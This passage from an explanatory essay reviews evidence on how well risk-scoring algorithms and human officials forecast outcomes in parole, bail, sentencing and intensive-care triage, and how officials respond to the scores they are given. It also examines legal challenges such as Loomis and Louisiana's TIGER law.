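| Any new arrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% | 52% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

Volunteers and COMPAS were again about equally accurate at predicting any new arrest. For violent crime, volunteers without feedback predicted far too many arrests, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare such arrests were. COMPAS was 89% accurate, but always answering "no" would have been at least as accurate.

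Lin and colleagues got a clearer result by testing how well forecasters ranked people by risk. They studied people on probation in a south-western state and added ten facts about matters such as work, drinking and friends. They then checked what share of those who later went to prison were in the half that each forecaster considered riskiest. With random selection, the share would be 50%. It was 58% for the volunteers, 74% for an established tool called LSI-R, and 80% for the researchers' own regression formula. The extra facts improved the formula's ranking but hardly changed the volunteers'.

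That result matters for parole because dossiers are long. But the volunteers were not board members and never met the defendants. All ten added facts came from the LSI-R, so the experiment could not show whether a hearing brings out something the tool misses. Evidence on professionals still favours formulas. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 41 studies in which statistical methods generally predicted better than clinicians, and were clearly better for violence and other crime.

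Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study disputed the new results, but everyone involved agreed that neither people nor algorithms predict almost perfectly. The two teams' results are compatible, because an attentive amateur can predict about as well as a formula when a few facts hold most of the useful information. People do worse than a formula when they have to combine many facts or judge how rare an outcome is.

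### Judges and bail

Bail decisions in New York City are a fairer test of officials than parole decisions, because judges had a narrower question to answer. In non-felony cases, they could legally hold a defendant before trial only because of the risk that he would not return to court.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and three other researchers, covers more than 500,000 of the city's cases from 2008 to 2013. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict missed court dates from the case information that judges had. They then estimated what would have happened if judges had jailed the same number of people but chosen those with the highest predicted risk. Missed court dates would have fallen by 24.7% and other crime by 11.1%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed 42% fewer people with no rise in missed court dates.

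Judges made their most obvious mistakes with the 1% of defendants who had the highest predicted risk. They released about half of these defendants, and those released missed court 3.6 times as often as the average defendant.

Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, but courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, which gives researchers some evidence. Lenient judges release some people of the kind that stricter judges jail, and researchers can see how those people behave. Kleinberg and colleagues also calculated a worst case, in which every jailed defendant would have missed court if released. Even then, the ranking would have reduced missed court dates by 14.4%.

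Averages hide large differences between judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that a small fraction of judges in another American city outperformed a bail algorithm, while most did not (NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from an economics research organisation). The economist Ashesh Rambachan analysed 758,027 bail decisions in New York City and found that at least 32% of the judges decided in ways that did not fit expected utility maximisation, the standard economic model in which a person weighs each possible outcome by its probability (reported in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*). A court that replaced all its judges with a formula would therefore lose a few who forecast better than the formula does. To keep them, it would first have to identify them, which takes many cases per judge.

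### New York's parole board

*An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022) gives the most detailed comparison for parole. It predicts arrests within three years for 4,168 men whom the New York board released between 2012 and 2015, using 91 facts about each man. Its method, Super Learner, fits several kinds of model and combines them with the weights that predict best on cases left out of the fitting.

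The AUC was 0.79 for any arrest and 0.72 for a violent felony arrest. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, describes 0.70 to 0.75 as good and 0.76 or more as excellent by the standards of the field. Even good tools get many people wrong. With an AUC of 0.72, when a man later arrested for a violent felony is compared with a man who was not, the tool ranks the first as lower risk 28% of the time.

Laqueur and Copus then ranked everyone who had a hearing by forecast risk and compared the board's choices with those it would have made by following the ranking. The table shows their estimates for 2015. Because the refused prisoners might be more dangerous than their records suggest, the last column assumes their true risk was twice the forecast.

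| | Board's decisions | Ranking by risk | Ranking, if refused prisoners' risk is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share released, with no rise in arrest rates | 20% | 80% | 49% |
| Any arrest, with the same number released | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Violent felony arrest, with the same number released | 6% | 2% | 3% |

Doubling the risk is a harsh assumption. The researchers checked the forecasts on 6,784 people whom the board had refused and who left prison when their sentences ended. The model had predicted that 9% of them would be arrested for a violent crime, and 11.7% were. Its forecasts for arrests of any kind were accurate.

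About 31% of the people the board released from 2012 to 2015 were arrested within three years. Laqueur and Copus predict that the figure would have been 35% if the board had released everybody. By that estimate, refusing four out of five applicants lowered the arrest rate among those released by only about four percentage points.

These results reflect poorly on the board's decisions, but they do not show that its members are bad at judging risk. About 1% of those released after a second-degree murder conviction were arrested again for a violent offence, compared with almost 12% of those convicted of third-degree burglary. The board seems to have required murderers to pose a much lower risk than burglars before releasing them. It may have wanted murderers to serve longer as punishment, or have feared bad publicity if one killed again after release. Laqueur and Copus say they cannot separate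 these motives from poor forecasting.

The board also had COMPAS scores, and a separate review of 168 hearings in which it refused parole found that most of the prisoners had low scores. The comparison is therefore between a ranking and a board that often decided on grounds other than those scores.

Most of the gain in the New York study would come from releasing low-risk people whom the board refused. Louisiana's law automates only refusals, so its board can still refuse such people. Supporters of the law could cite the study as evidence that a formula can forecast better than a board, but not as evidence that the law would achieve most of that gain. Laqueur and Copus offer their model as a way to assess how well a board is doing, and do not recommend letting it decide parole.

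### The dispute about meal breaks

People who argue for algorithms in court often cite *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges who headed parole boards. Most of the rulings were on parole, and the others concerned requests such as removing an electronic tag. The share of rulings that favoured the prisoner fell from about 65% at the start of each session to almost zero just before the judge's next food break, then returned to about 65% afterwards. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of refusing.

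The argument holds only if the order of the cases was unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed people who worked in the system for *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* and found that the order was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually came last. Those prisoners made up about a third of the cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they took lawyers into account, but they did not report whether it was as large as before.

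Time management could also produce much of the pattern. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who never gets tired or makes a biased decision, but who will not start a case that would run past the break. In the simulation, 36% of all cases deserve a favourable ruling. When five minutes remain, only 12% of those cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the others. The share of favourable rulings among cases that fit is then

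(0.36 × 0.12) ÷ (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 13%

The longer cases move to the start of the next session, which raises the share of favourable rulings there. The simulated judge produces a drop similar to the one in Israel, even though every prisoner gets the ruling he deserves. This explanation requires judges to guess roughly how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Danziger and colleagues say that judges had no details of a case in advance. When Glöckner removed that foresight from the simulation, the drop shrank to about 15%, and what remained came from the way the original researchers had trimmed their data.

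*Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022), a much larger study, found little evidence that hunger makes judges harsher. It analysed 96,318 bail hearings in a large American city. After adjusting for differences between cases, it found that release rates fell by about six percentage points in the hours before lunch and before dinner. But the rates did not rise again after the meal, as they should have if food and rest made judges more lenient. Bail hearings differ from parole hearings, so this does not refute the Israeli result, but it makes an effect of 65 points very hard to believe.

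Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, objects to using the Israeli study as an argument for AI in law. If judges really freed or detained people according to when they last ate, almost any software would look like an improvement and would need little checking. The New York studies are better evidence for using AI, because they show a smaller fault in bail judges and measure the difference a particular model would have made.

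### Doctors and intensive care

In medicine, much of the research compares new models with old scores instead of with doctors. Developers use scores such as SOFA as the reference point when they report how well their models predict death (Barboi, Tzavelis and Muhammad, 2022, *Comparison of Severity of Illness Scores and Artificial Intelligence Models*). The newer models often do better than the old scores. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a 2026 review, describes one that predicted deaths from sepsis with an AUC of 0.873 on a large database of hospital records and 0.844 in Chinese teaching hospitals. These results show that the model also works on patients from elsewhere, but not that it predicts better than doctors. The 87% accuracy that the Brazilian developers reported for their bed-request models has the same limitation.

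In *PREMIUMS*, Depauw, Bogaert and colleagues (2022) asked doctors and nurses at a university hospital in Ghent, Belgium, to estimate their intensive care patients' risk of dying. The staff made their estimates within a day of each patient's admission, and the study covered 602 admissions. On average, they put the risk of dying in the unit at 15.1%, but 8.5% of the patients died there. They also overestimated deaths during the whole hospital stay, at 19.9% compared with an actual 14.1%.

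The effect of this pessimism depends on how staff use the estimate. Exaggerating every patient's risk by the same proportion doesn't change the order of the queue or the AUC. But if a hospital refuses intensive care to anyone whose estimated chance of survival is too low, some patients would miss out on a bed because of the pessimism. The forecasts could then even look more accurate than they were, because patients who are refused treatment are more likely to die.

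Doctors also disagree widely about which admissions are appropriate, according to *The Perceived Likelihood of Outcome of Critical Care Patients* (Dahine, Mardini and Jayaraman, 2016). If two doctors would give the same patient different priorities, the patient's chance of a bed depends partly on who is on duty.

An algorithm can reduce this variation. In *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions*, nine senior doctors assessed 40 descriptions based on real patients. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that removes the agreement expected by chance:

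kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two doctors who agree on 80% of cases, when they would agree on 50% by chance, have a kappa of 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. In the study, the nine doctors' priorities had a kappa of 0.61 when based on the algorithm and a lower kappa when set by intuition.

Even with the algorithm, the typical rate of exact agreement was only 64%. The rules were fixed, so the doctors presumably interpreted the same patient differently. Software like Core-MG could have this problem too.

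An algorithm can also be consistent without being accurate. The researchers compared the algorithm's priorities with those of two investigators who had read the patients' full records, and agreement was good (median kappa 0.72). But those investigators could have been wrong about who would benefit from a bed.

Minas Gerais could run a better test with its own data. For a few weeks, regulating doctors would record their own priority for each patient before seeing the software's. Researchers could then check whether the doctors' priorities or the software's better predicted who deteriorated while waiting. The test would still not measure how much an intensive care bed would have helped.

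### Testing a language model

The tools in these studies work from lists of facts such as age, arrests or blood pressure. A language model could also read the rest of a person's file, including psychologists' reports and letters from family. It might then use evidence that a regression formula misses, so newer systems could be more accurate than COMPAS.

A language model would need extra tests because, unlike a regression formula, it may change its answer when someone rewords the file. Testers could give it several versions of each case that keep the facts but change the wording, the order of the documents or the person's name. If a prisoner gets a 25% risk under one name and 40% under another, the model's average accuracy might still look excellent, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Testers could do the same for patients waiting for a bed, changing details that should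 not affect their priority.

Testing a language model on old cases can also give misleading results. ProPublica published its Broward County data in 2016, so a language model's training data may include the defendants' outcomes. A sounder test would have the model forecast outcomes that are not yet known, though researchers would have to wait two or three years for the results.

### What a better forecast leaves open

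Even with a more accurate forecast, New York would still have to choose how to use it. With the same ranking, the state could keep releasing 20% of applicants and cut violent arrests among them by half or more, or it could release at least twice as many people at the existing arrest rate. A legislature worried about crime might choose the first policy, and one worried about prison numbers might choose the second.

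The ranking also can't show how much risk justifies keeping someone in prison. Suppose ten prisoners each have a 10% chance of a violent arrest within three years. If the board refuses them all and they wait two years for another hearing, as can happen in New York, they serve a total of 20 more years to delay or prevent about one violent arrest. Some people would find that acceptable and others outrageous, even if they all agreed on the 10% figure.

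Hospitals face the same difficulty when only one bed is free. Suppose doctors know that intensive care would raise one patient's chance of survival from 40% to 70%, and another's from 5% to 30%. The first patient would gain slightly more from the bed, but the second will almost certainly die without it. A doctor who wants to save the most lives should choose the first patient, while one who believes the sickest person has the strongest claim should choose the second.

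## What officials do when they are given a score

Governments that adopt a score usually say that a person still makes the final decision. Minas Gerais says so about its bed platform, and Catalonia says so about RisCanvi, the risk tool its prisons have used since 2009. A patient or prisoner can learn from this who signs the decision, but not whether that person would ever decide against the score.

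Officials respond to scores in four main ways. They may accept the score without checking it. They may override it because they know something relevant that it leaves out, or for a poor reason, such as sympathy for one kind of defendant over another. They may also cite it to defend a decision they would have made anyway or would not have dared to make alone. Override rates are easy to measure but do not distinguish between these responses. An official who agrees with a score 97% of the time may be careless, or may have examined every case closely and found little to object to.

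### Staff who almost always agree

According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, staff interview each prisoner every six months and record risk factors, ten in the short version of the assessment and 43 in the full one. RisCanvi turns these into risk levels for five outcomes, including violent reoffending and self-harm. About 100 staff members, called validators, then decide whether the level fits the person. Prisons use the result when they consider leave, transfers and parole.

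Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' rating matched that of the RisCanvi software in at least 95% of cases. The magazine Telos, citing the newspaper La Vanguardia, reported that staff had contradicted RisCanvi in 3.2% of 89,638 uses.

These figures are less damning than they look, partly because they concern the risk level, and Camps said that a high level does not prevent a prisoner from being let out and a low one does not guarantee it. Staff also supply the answers that the software uses. A psychologist who thinks a prisoner is dangerous can answer doubtful questions in ways that raise the risk level, and then has no reason to object to the result.

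Even so, 97% is a high rate of agreement with a fallible tool. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an official audit, gave the full version an AUC of 0.65 for reoffending in general and 0.68 for violent reoffending. Of the people who went on to reoffend, the formula had put 81% at medium or low risk. Two assessors this accurate, working independently, would probably disagree much more than 3% of the time. The justice department told the newspaper Ara that an external audit had found the tool's predictions robust and comparable to those of similar tools abroad. Dribia did find comparable AUCs, but that does not help a validator spot the people the formula misses.

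Martínez Cristóbal blames the deference on automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer suggests, and on pressure within the public administration to be cautious. This is plausible, but the argument is based on laws, technical evaluations and official documents, not on observing staff at work. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, an audit that tried to reverse-engineer the tool, points to a simpler explanation, which is that people find it hard to say what is wrong with a rating when they don't know what produced it. Euronews (2024) reports that the auditors found the calculations "opaque" and that frontline staff were confused about how the tool reached the final risk level.

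Dribia found that the software had no documentation and that any change depended on one outside consultant. Dribia proposed a replacement model that would show how much each factor contributed to a prisoner's rating. A validator could then see, for example, that a high rating was mostly due to a drug problem the prisoner had since overcome.

Decisions about leave and security levels then go to each prison's treatment board. Pedrosa (2025), in *Las Juntas de Tratamiento en prisión*, counted about 872 such decisions a week in 2023 across 13 prisons, or 67 per board. At ten minutes each, they would take a board 11 hours a week, and boards have other business. Board members told Pedrosa that they discuss a prisoner's first leave but approve routine later ones without discussion.

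The boards changed 13.1% of the classifications that staff proposed, and about nine in ten changes made conditions stricter. In the four open prisons, they changed 4 out of 1,070. The boards were changing staff proposals, not RisCanvi ratings, and Pedrosa warns that some of the changes may have been a routine step while staff arranged housing. Although the prisons shared a tool, the board at Ponent approved 63% of leave requests, compared with 79% at Puig de les Basses. Pedrosa doubts that differences between their prisoners explain such gaps.

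### A forecast that adds little

In 2008 and early 2009, people on parole in Pennsylvania killed several people, including two police officers, and the state then paid more attention to predicting violence. In *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*, Berk (2016) studied what happened when members of the state's parole board began to receive machine-learning forecasts. Each forecast predicted an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for another crime, or no arrest, and came with a reliability rating.

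Between July and December 2012, some forecasts arrived too late for the hearing. Whether a forecast arrived in time had little to do with the prisoner, so comparing hearings with and without one is almost like a randomised experiment. The main exception was that people in prison for violent crimes were more likely to have a forecast ready, so Berk reported their results separately. Among 14,283 prisoners at their first hearing, the board released 62% when it had no forecast and 58% when it had one. The table shows the share released when the forecast had a high reliability rating.

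| Forecast | In prison for a nonviolent crime: board had no forecast | Board had forecast | In prison for a violent crime: board had no forecast | Board had forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 70% | 73% | 58% | 60% |
| Nonviolent arrest | 51% | 52% | 47% | 45% |
| Violent arrest | 54% | 39% | 40% | 41% |

The release rate changed much only for people imprisoned for nonviolent crimes who were forecast to commit violence. It fell from 54% to 39%. A forecast should matter most for this group, because the board cannot see the danger from their current conviction. In other cases, members released the people with the best forecasts most often, whether or not they had seen the forecasts. The board had long used other risk tools, which drew on much of the same information.

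Berk also used a statistical model of the board's behaviour to project what the board would have decided if every forecast had arrived on time. The model projected release for 48% of the people the board had refused and refusal for 17% of those it had released. But such models failed to reproduce about 30% of the board's real decisions, and the projected reversals make up roughly 29% of cases, so the model's ordinary errors could account for nearly all of them.

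The evidence on arrests is more encouraging. Berk compared people released before and after the forecasts became routine, allowing for a trend over time. After the change, the odds of an arrest for a nonviolent crime, relative to no arrest, were 19% lower, and the odds for a violent crime were 34% lower. Given Berk's base rates, that would mean a fall from 29% to about 25% in arrests for nonviolent crimes and from 3.6% to about 2.5% in arrests for violent crimes.

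It is hard to see how the board could have caused this drop when it barely changed its decisions. Berk suggests that the decisions may have changed more after the trial months, and that discussing the forecasts may have led members to read the rest of the file more carefully. A change in supervision or prison practice at about the same time could also have caused the drop, though Berk knew of none.

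### Judges with other aims

Virginia introduced a risk score in 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. It recommended the lowest-risk quarter for diversion, which meant probation or a shorter term in jail instead of the usual sentence. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just above and below the cut-off, who should differ in little except the recommendation. Those who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

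The judges noticed the score, but they diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended for diversion and seem to have used it less over time. The courts locked up as many of these defendants as before, and there was no robust sign that reoffending fell. The later journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also found no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in imprisonment.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so they received higher risk scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that using the score raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

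Whether the judges were right to resist the scores depends on what a sentence is for. If the aim is to prevent crime, they released some of the people most likely to commit it. If a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same theft, they corrected for blame, which the score does not measure. An English parole panel would find it harder to defend its decisions this way, because it may consider only risk.

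Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences. But the gap grew in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score.

### A judge who did better than the score

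The best-designed of these studies comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether people who have been arrested must pay cash bail or can go home after signing a promise to return to court. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime, and a fixed rule turns the scores into a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, decided at random whether the judge saw the PSA in each of 1,891 cases. The researchers had the recommendation for every case, including those where the judge didn't see it.

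| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature release, though the PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, though the PSA recommended signature release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

In most cases where judges agreed with the PSA, they would have made the same decision without it. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The same comparison is missing for Catalonia. An agreement rate of 97% would be unremarkable if validators chose the same level as RisCanvi 90% of the time without seeing its rating, but if they did so 60% of the time, seeing the rating would be eliminating most of their disagreements with it.

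The PSA did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, where an accurate decision means cash bail for people who would otherwise miss court or reoffend and signature release for everyone else. Following the PSA every time would have been worse, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have attended court and not reoffended if released, especially nonwhite people. On the whole, then, the judge was right to override it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model as a replacement for the judge, and it too did worse than the judge.

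This result may differ from the New York bail research, in which a machine-learning model chose better than most judges, because the PSA is a simpler tool and the rule attached to it leaned towards cash bail. The Wisconsin data were also interim, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that an earlier analysis of the trial looked at only one judge. That judge may have been one of the few who forecast better than a formula.

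### Scores as cover

Virginia also gave judges a score for people convicted of rape or sexual assault. A high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and no score lowered it. Yet average sentences for rape fell after Virginia introduced the score.

Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges used low scores to protect themselves politically. In interviews, judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A judge who gave a lighter sentence could point to the low score as a second opinion if the defendant reoffended. The researchers also considered whether the scores had convinced judges that low-scoring defendants were less dangerous than they had thought.

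If a score does shield officials from blame, it does so only when they follow it. Suppose a parole board member releases a prisoner with a moderate rating who then kills somebody. She now has to explain why she ignored a written warning, which she would not have had to do before the tool existed. If she refuses parole to a prisoner who would have committed no more crimes, nobody will ask her about it. A score can therefore make officials more willing to take a chance on people with low ratings and more cautious about everyone else, even if they privately think the score is wrong.

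### Louisiana's board before the 2024 law

From 2018 until the new law took effect, members of Louisiana's parole board could use the TIGER score as they liked. Former members told ProPublica that some of their colleagues refused everyone with a moderate or high rating. Tony Marabella, a retired criminal court judge who served on the board for four years, said, "If someone was a moderate risk, I wasn't going to throw them out." He gave more weight than the score to a prisoner's disciplinary record and courses, and to whether the warden or the victims supported release.

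A prisoner's chances therefore depended partly on which board members heard the case. Suppose two of seven members always refused people with moderate ratings, and the board drew its panels of three at random. At least one of those two members would sit on 25 of the 35 possible panels, or 71%. If release required a unanimous vote, those panels would always refuse a prisoner with a moderate rating.

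Alonzo Allen's parole panel was willing to look beyond his score. It had reasons to hesitate, because his parole had been revoked twice and prison staff had written him up for contraband, including a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. But Jerry Goodwin, the warden, told the panel that Allen had kept taking classes after he had earned the maximum time off his sentence for them. This suggests that he wasn't taking them just to get out. Alvin Roche' Jr., the member who questioned the score, asked Allen whether he could prove it wrong. Allen said he could, and the panel voted unanimously to release him.

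Someone who had seen Allen in prison gave the panel information that TIGER leaves out, and the panel could act on it. Calvin Alexander had the same rating and a similar criminal history, but by the time his hearing came up in 2024, no panel could hear his case.

Nearly four years later, Allen had not violated his parole, but one success proves little. If his moderate rating meant a 40% risk, we would expect 60% of prisoners with that rating to stay out of trouble even if the board picked them by lottery.

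One success is weak evidence that the board picks well. Suppose we start by thinking there is a 50% chance that the board picks well and 80% of the moderate-risk people it releases succeed, and a 50% chance that it picks no better than a lottery and 60% succeed. After one success, the probability that it picks well rises to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. Ten successes in a row would raise it to about 95%, but only if somebody chose the ten cases without knowing how they turned out. Reporters looking for a former prisoner to interview are more likely to find one who is doing well. Allen had also not yet reached the five years over which Louisiana usually counts returns to prison.

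The state could get much better evidence from its own files. It could compare how often people with a moderate or high rating returned to prison after the board paroled them between 2018 and 2024 with how often people with similar scores and ages returned after leaving at the end of their sentences. If the parolees returned much less often, that would suggest that the board had learned something at the hearings that the score didn't capture, although supervision might explain some of the difference.

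Three former parole board members, including Keith Jones, did not object to TIGER as one factor among many. Jones did object to a score that takes away the board's authority, asking, "Why have a parole board?"

### Doctors and nurses

None of these studies took place in a hospital, where staff can often examine the patient and find out within hours whether a score was wrong. Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed 16 American professionals and researchers, six of them in medicine. One doctor said the best clinicians "personalize their decisions around the patient" instead of relying on statistics. Another interviewee said doctors are used to asking colleagues for second opinions and can question them, while many AI tools offer one recommendation and no discussion.

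Six interviewees are too few to show how often doctors override scores, and people may overestimate their own independence. The triage experiment with nine senior doctors gives the interviewees' account some support. Those doctors often chose different priorities for the same patient even when they all used the algorithm, although they weren't working through a real queue of patients.

How officials respond to a score probably depends a great deal on the setting. If a deterioration score, which warns hospital staff that a patient is getting worse, flags 20 patients a week on a ward and two of them are in real danger, a nurse who hurries to every alarm will find nothing urgent nine times out of ten. The nurse may begin to respond more slowly to all of them, and eventually ignore the score. A doctor who assigns beds from another city may instead rely too much on the score, because she cannot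 see the patient, has little other information to weigh against it, and gets through the queue faster by accepting it.

### What a real review needs

Minas Gerais says that regulating doctors reassess every request after Core-MG's software first classifies it. For this to protect patients, the doctors need time, information that the software lacks, authority to change the result, and no penalty for changing it. The state also needs to keep a record of the reviews so that others can tell whether they work.

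The most obvious difficulty is time. Doctors would need about 375 hours a day to spend even five minutes on each request. According to Agência Minas, the platform handled the admission of more than 120,000 people in its first month. The state could have doctors skim routine requests and spend longer on patients close to getting a bed, much as the Catalan boards concentrate on a prisoner's first leave. But a gravely ill patient with a mistakenly low score would then get the shortest review. Doctors would also need to look closely at a random sample of low-priority cases and at any patient whose hospital reports that their condition has worsened.

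More time helps only if the doctor has other information to consider. Bruna Valadares, a nurse who works on bed management at a hospital in Juiz de Fora, told Agência Minas that the state centre uses the data hospitals enter to work out who needs priority. If a blood pressure reading is six hours old, the software and the doctor will make the same mistake. Attached test results help, and a telephone call to whoever is treating the patient would often help more. Pennsylvania's board had plenty of experience, but its files and the forecasts overlapped so much that neither added much information to the other.

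It is unclear how much authority the doctors have over the score. Rebeca Molina's sister says that the platform would accept only a 6.8, and the state has not addressed this in its reported replies. The state could enter an invented patient and let observers watch a regulating doctor try to raise the score, which would settle in an afternoon whether doctors can do so.

Rules can subtly penalise some decisions by requiring officials to explain them. Virginia's judges have to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, and since 2009 legislators have considered their compliance when deciding whether to reappoint them. But a judge who ignored a recommendation for diversion and imposed the usual jail term was still within the guidelines, so the judge didn't have to explain jailing a low-risk defendant. New York's parole rules, by contrast, require the board to give specific reasons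 when it refuses to release someone whose scores favour release.

If doctors managing a hospital queue had to fill in a form only when they disagreed with the software, agreeing would be the quickest choice on a busy night. Minas Gerais could instead ask for a one-line reason in every case, or have doctors enter their own priority for each patient before they see the software's. It would also need to promise not to rank doctors by how often they agree with the software.

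The record should show the software's classification, the doctor's classification, the reason for any change, how long the review took and what happened to the patient. Suppose doctors raise the priority of 200 patients in a month, and 60 of them deteriorate within a day. Among 200 others with the same original score whose priority the doctors left unchanged, 20 deteriorate. The doctors are evidently noticing something that the software doesn't detect, and the developers should find out what it is. The difference in risk may be even larger than these figures suggest, because the patients who moved up probably got beds sooner. If both groups deteriorated equally often, the doctors would probably be moving some patients ahead of others for no medical benefit.

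## Reasons, hearings, appeals and responsibility

Calvin Alexander, the 70-year-old whose parole hearing Louisiana cancelled, could object to TIGER even if it were as accurate as any forecast of behaviour can be and erred no more often about Black prisoners than about white ones. He could still complain that he had no way to improve his rating, that nobody would explain it to him and that nobody had listened to him first. These complaints concern how the state treats him, so a better formula would not resolve them. The law supports some of them, though often more weakly than people might expect.

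### Being judged as an individual

Any risk score describes a group of people with similar records, not one person. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Philosophy of AI, 2026) argues that someone facing a life-changing decision deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me".

Eric Loomis made a similar complaint to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the best-known American case on risk scores. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge gave the rating as one reason for refusing probation. Loomis was sentenced to six years in prison and five more under supervision. He argued that the constitution entitled him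 to an individual sentence and that the score was about other people.

The court agreed that COMPAS can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person. A young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision before can score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. The court still upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider a score alongside other evidence, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. These limits are hard to separate in practice, because a judge who thinks someone can't be supervised safely will usually send them to prison.

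A defender of scores can reply that all prediction works from similar cases. A parole board member who trusts a prisoner with a job waiting is relying on what happened to other prisoners with jobs. The warden said that Alonzo Allen kept taking classes after they stopped earning him time off, and this was evidence only because people who do that tend to be sincere. A doctor who knows that a drug cures 90% of patients with a certain infection has a good reason to give it to the next one, so Susienka goes too far in writing that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability.

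The reply is right about prediction, but it doesn't justify fixing in advance which facts may count. Unlike Allen, Alexander could not add to what the board knew about him. Alexander, who cannot read or write, told ProPublica in answers dictated to a fellow prisoner that people in prison had lost hope of reducing their time and had turned to drugs and violence. That is one man's account, but it is what we would expect if good conduct no longer brings parole closer. A state could keep a formula made of fixed facts and still let a panel weigh a prisoner's conduct against the result.

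Hospital patients have a narrower version of this complaint. A patient can reasonably expect his place in the queue to change as his illness changes, though he can't earn a bed by good behaviour and most people would not want a system in which he could.

### A new rule for an old sentence

Alexander was already in prison when Louisiana changed the rule. The US Constitution forbids states from increasing the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that the risk-score rule appears to do this. The chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence, and the rule ties that chance to a score prisoners cannot lower.

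The state could answer that Alexander never had a right to parole, only a right to ask for it, and that the length of his sentence has not changed. The Supreme Court has allowed some retroactive changes to parole rules on roughly this ground. Under *Garner v. Jones* (2000), a prisoner must show a significant risk that the change will keep him in prison longer.

Louisiana's records could supply that evidence. Alexander had about five years left to serve. If the old board would have released one in five prisoners like him, barring them all from parole adds an average of one year to their time in prison. If it would have released one in a hundred, the average is about 18 days, and Starr's argument becomes much harder to win. A court would want to know what share of moderate-risk prisoners the board paroled before August 2024.

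### Being told the reasons

Alexander said of the scores, "We have no idea of how they come up with these". Northpointe treated the weights in COMPAS as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see them. A defence expert testified that the judge did not know whether the software compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin replied that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including his 12 earlier arrests, so he could correct any mistakes and use other facts to argue that the score was wrong.

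This lets a defendant check the inputs but not the calculation. Suppose a programmer typed 0.8 as the weight for a revoked parole in the invented formula from the section on parole scores, when the data supported 0.08. The man with one revocation would get a risk of 40% instead of 25%, even though every answer on his form was correct.

The court required any presentence report that includes a COMPAS score to warn the judge, among other things, that the company keeps its method secret, that nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. The court did not decide whether COMPAS was accurate, and said it could not evaluate the research. Loomis also objected that COMPAS takes sex into account. The court found that this made the tool more accurate and did not violate due process.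 It didn't consider whether it violated equal protection, because Loomis had not made that claim.

Justice Abrahamson's separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* would have required judges to reason meaningfully about the score on the record. The trial judge's explanation shows why this might help. He gave Loomis's criminal history and risk score as separate reasons for refusing probation, but the COMPAS score draws largely on criminal history, so he may have counted the same arrests twice.

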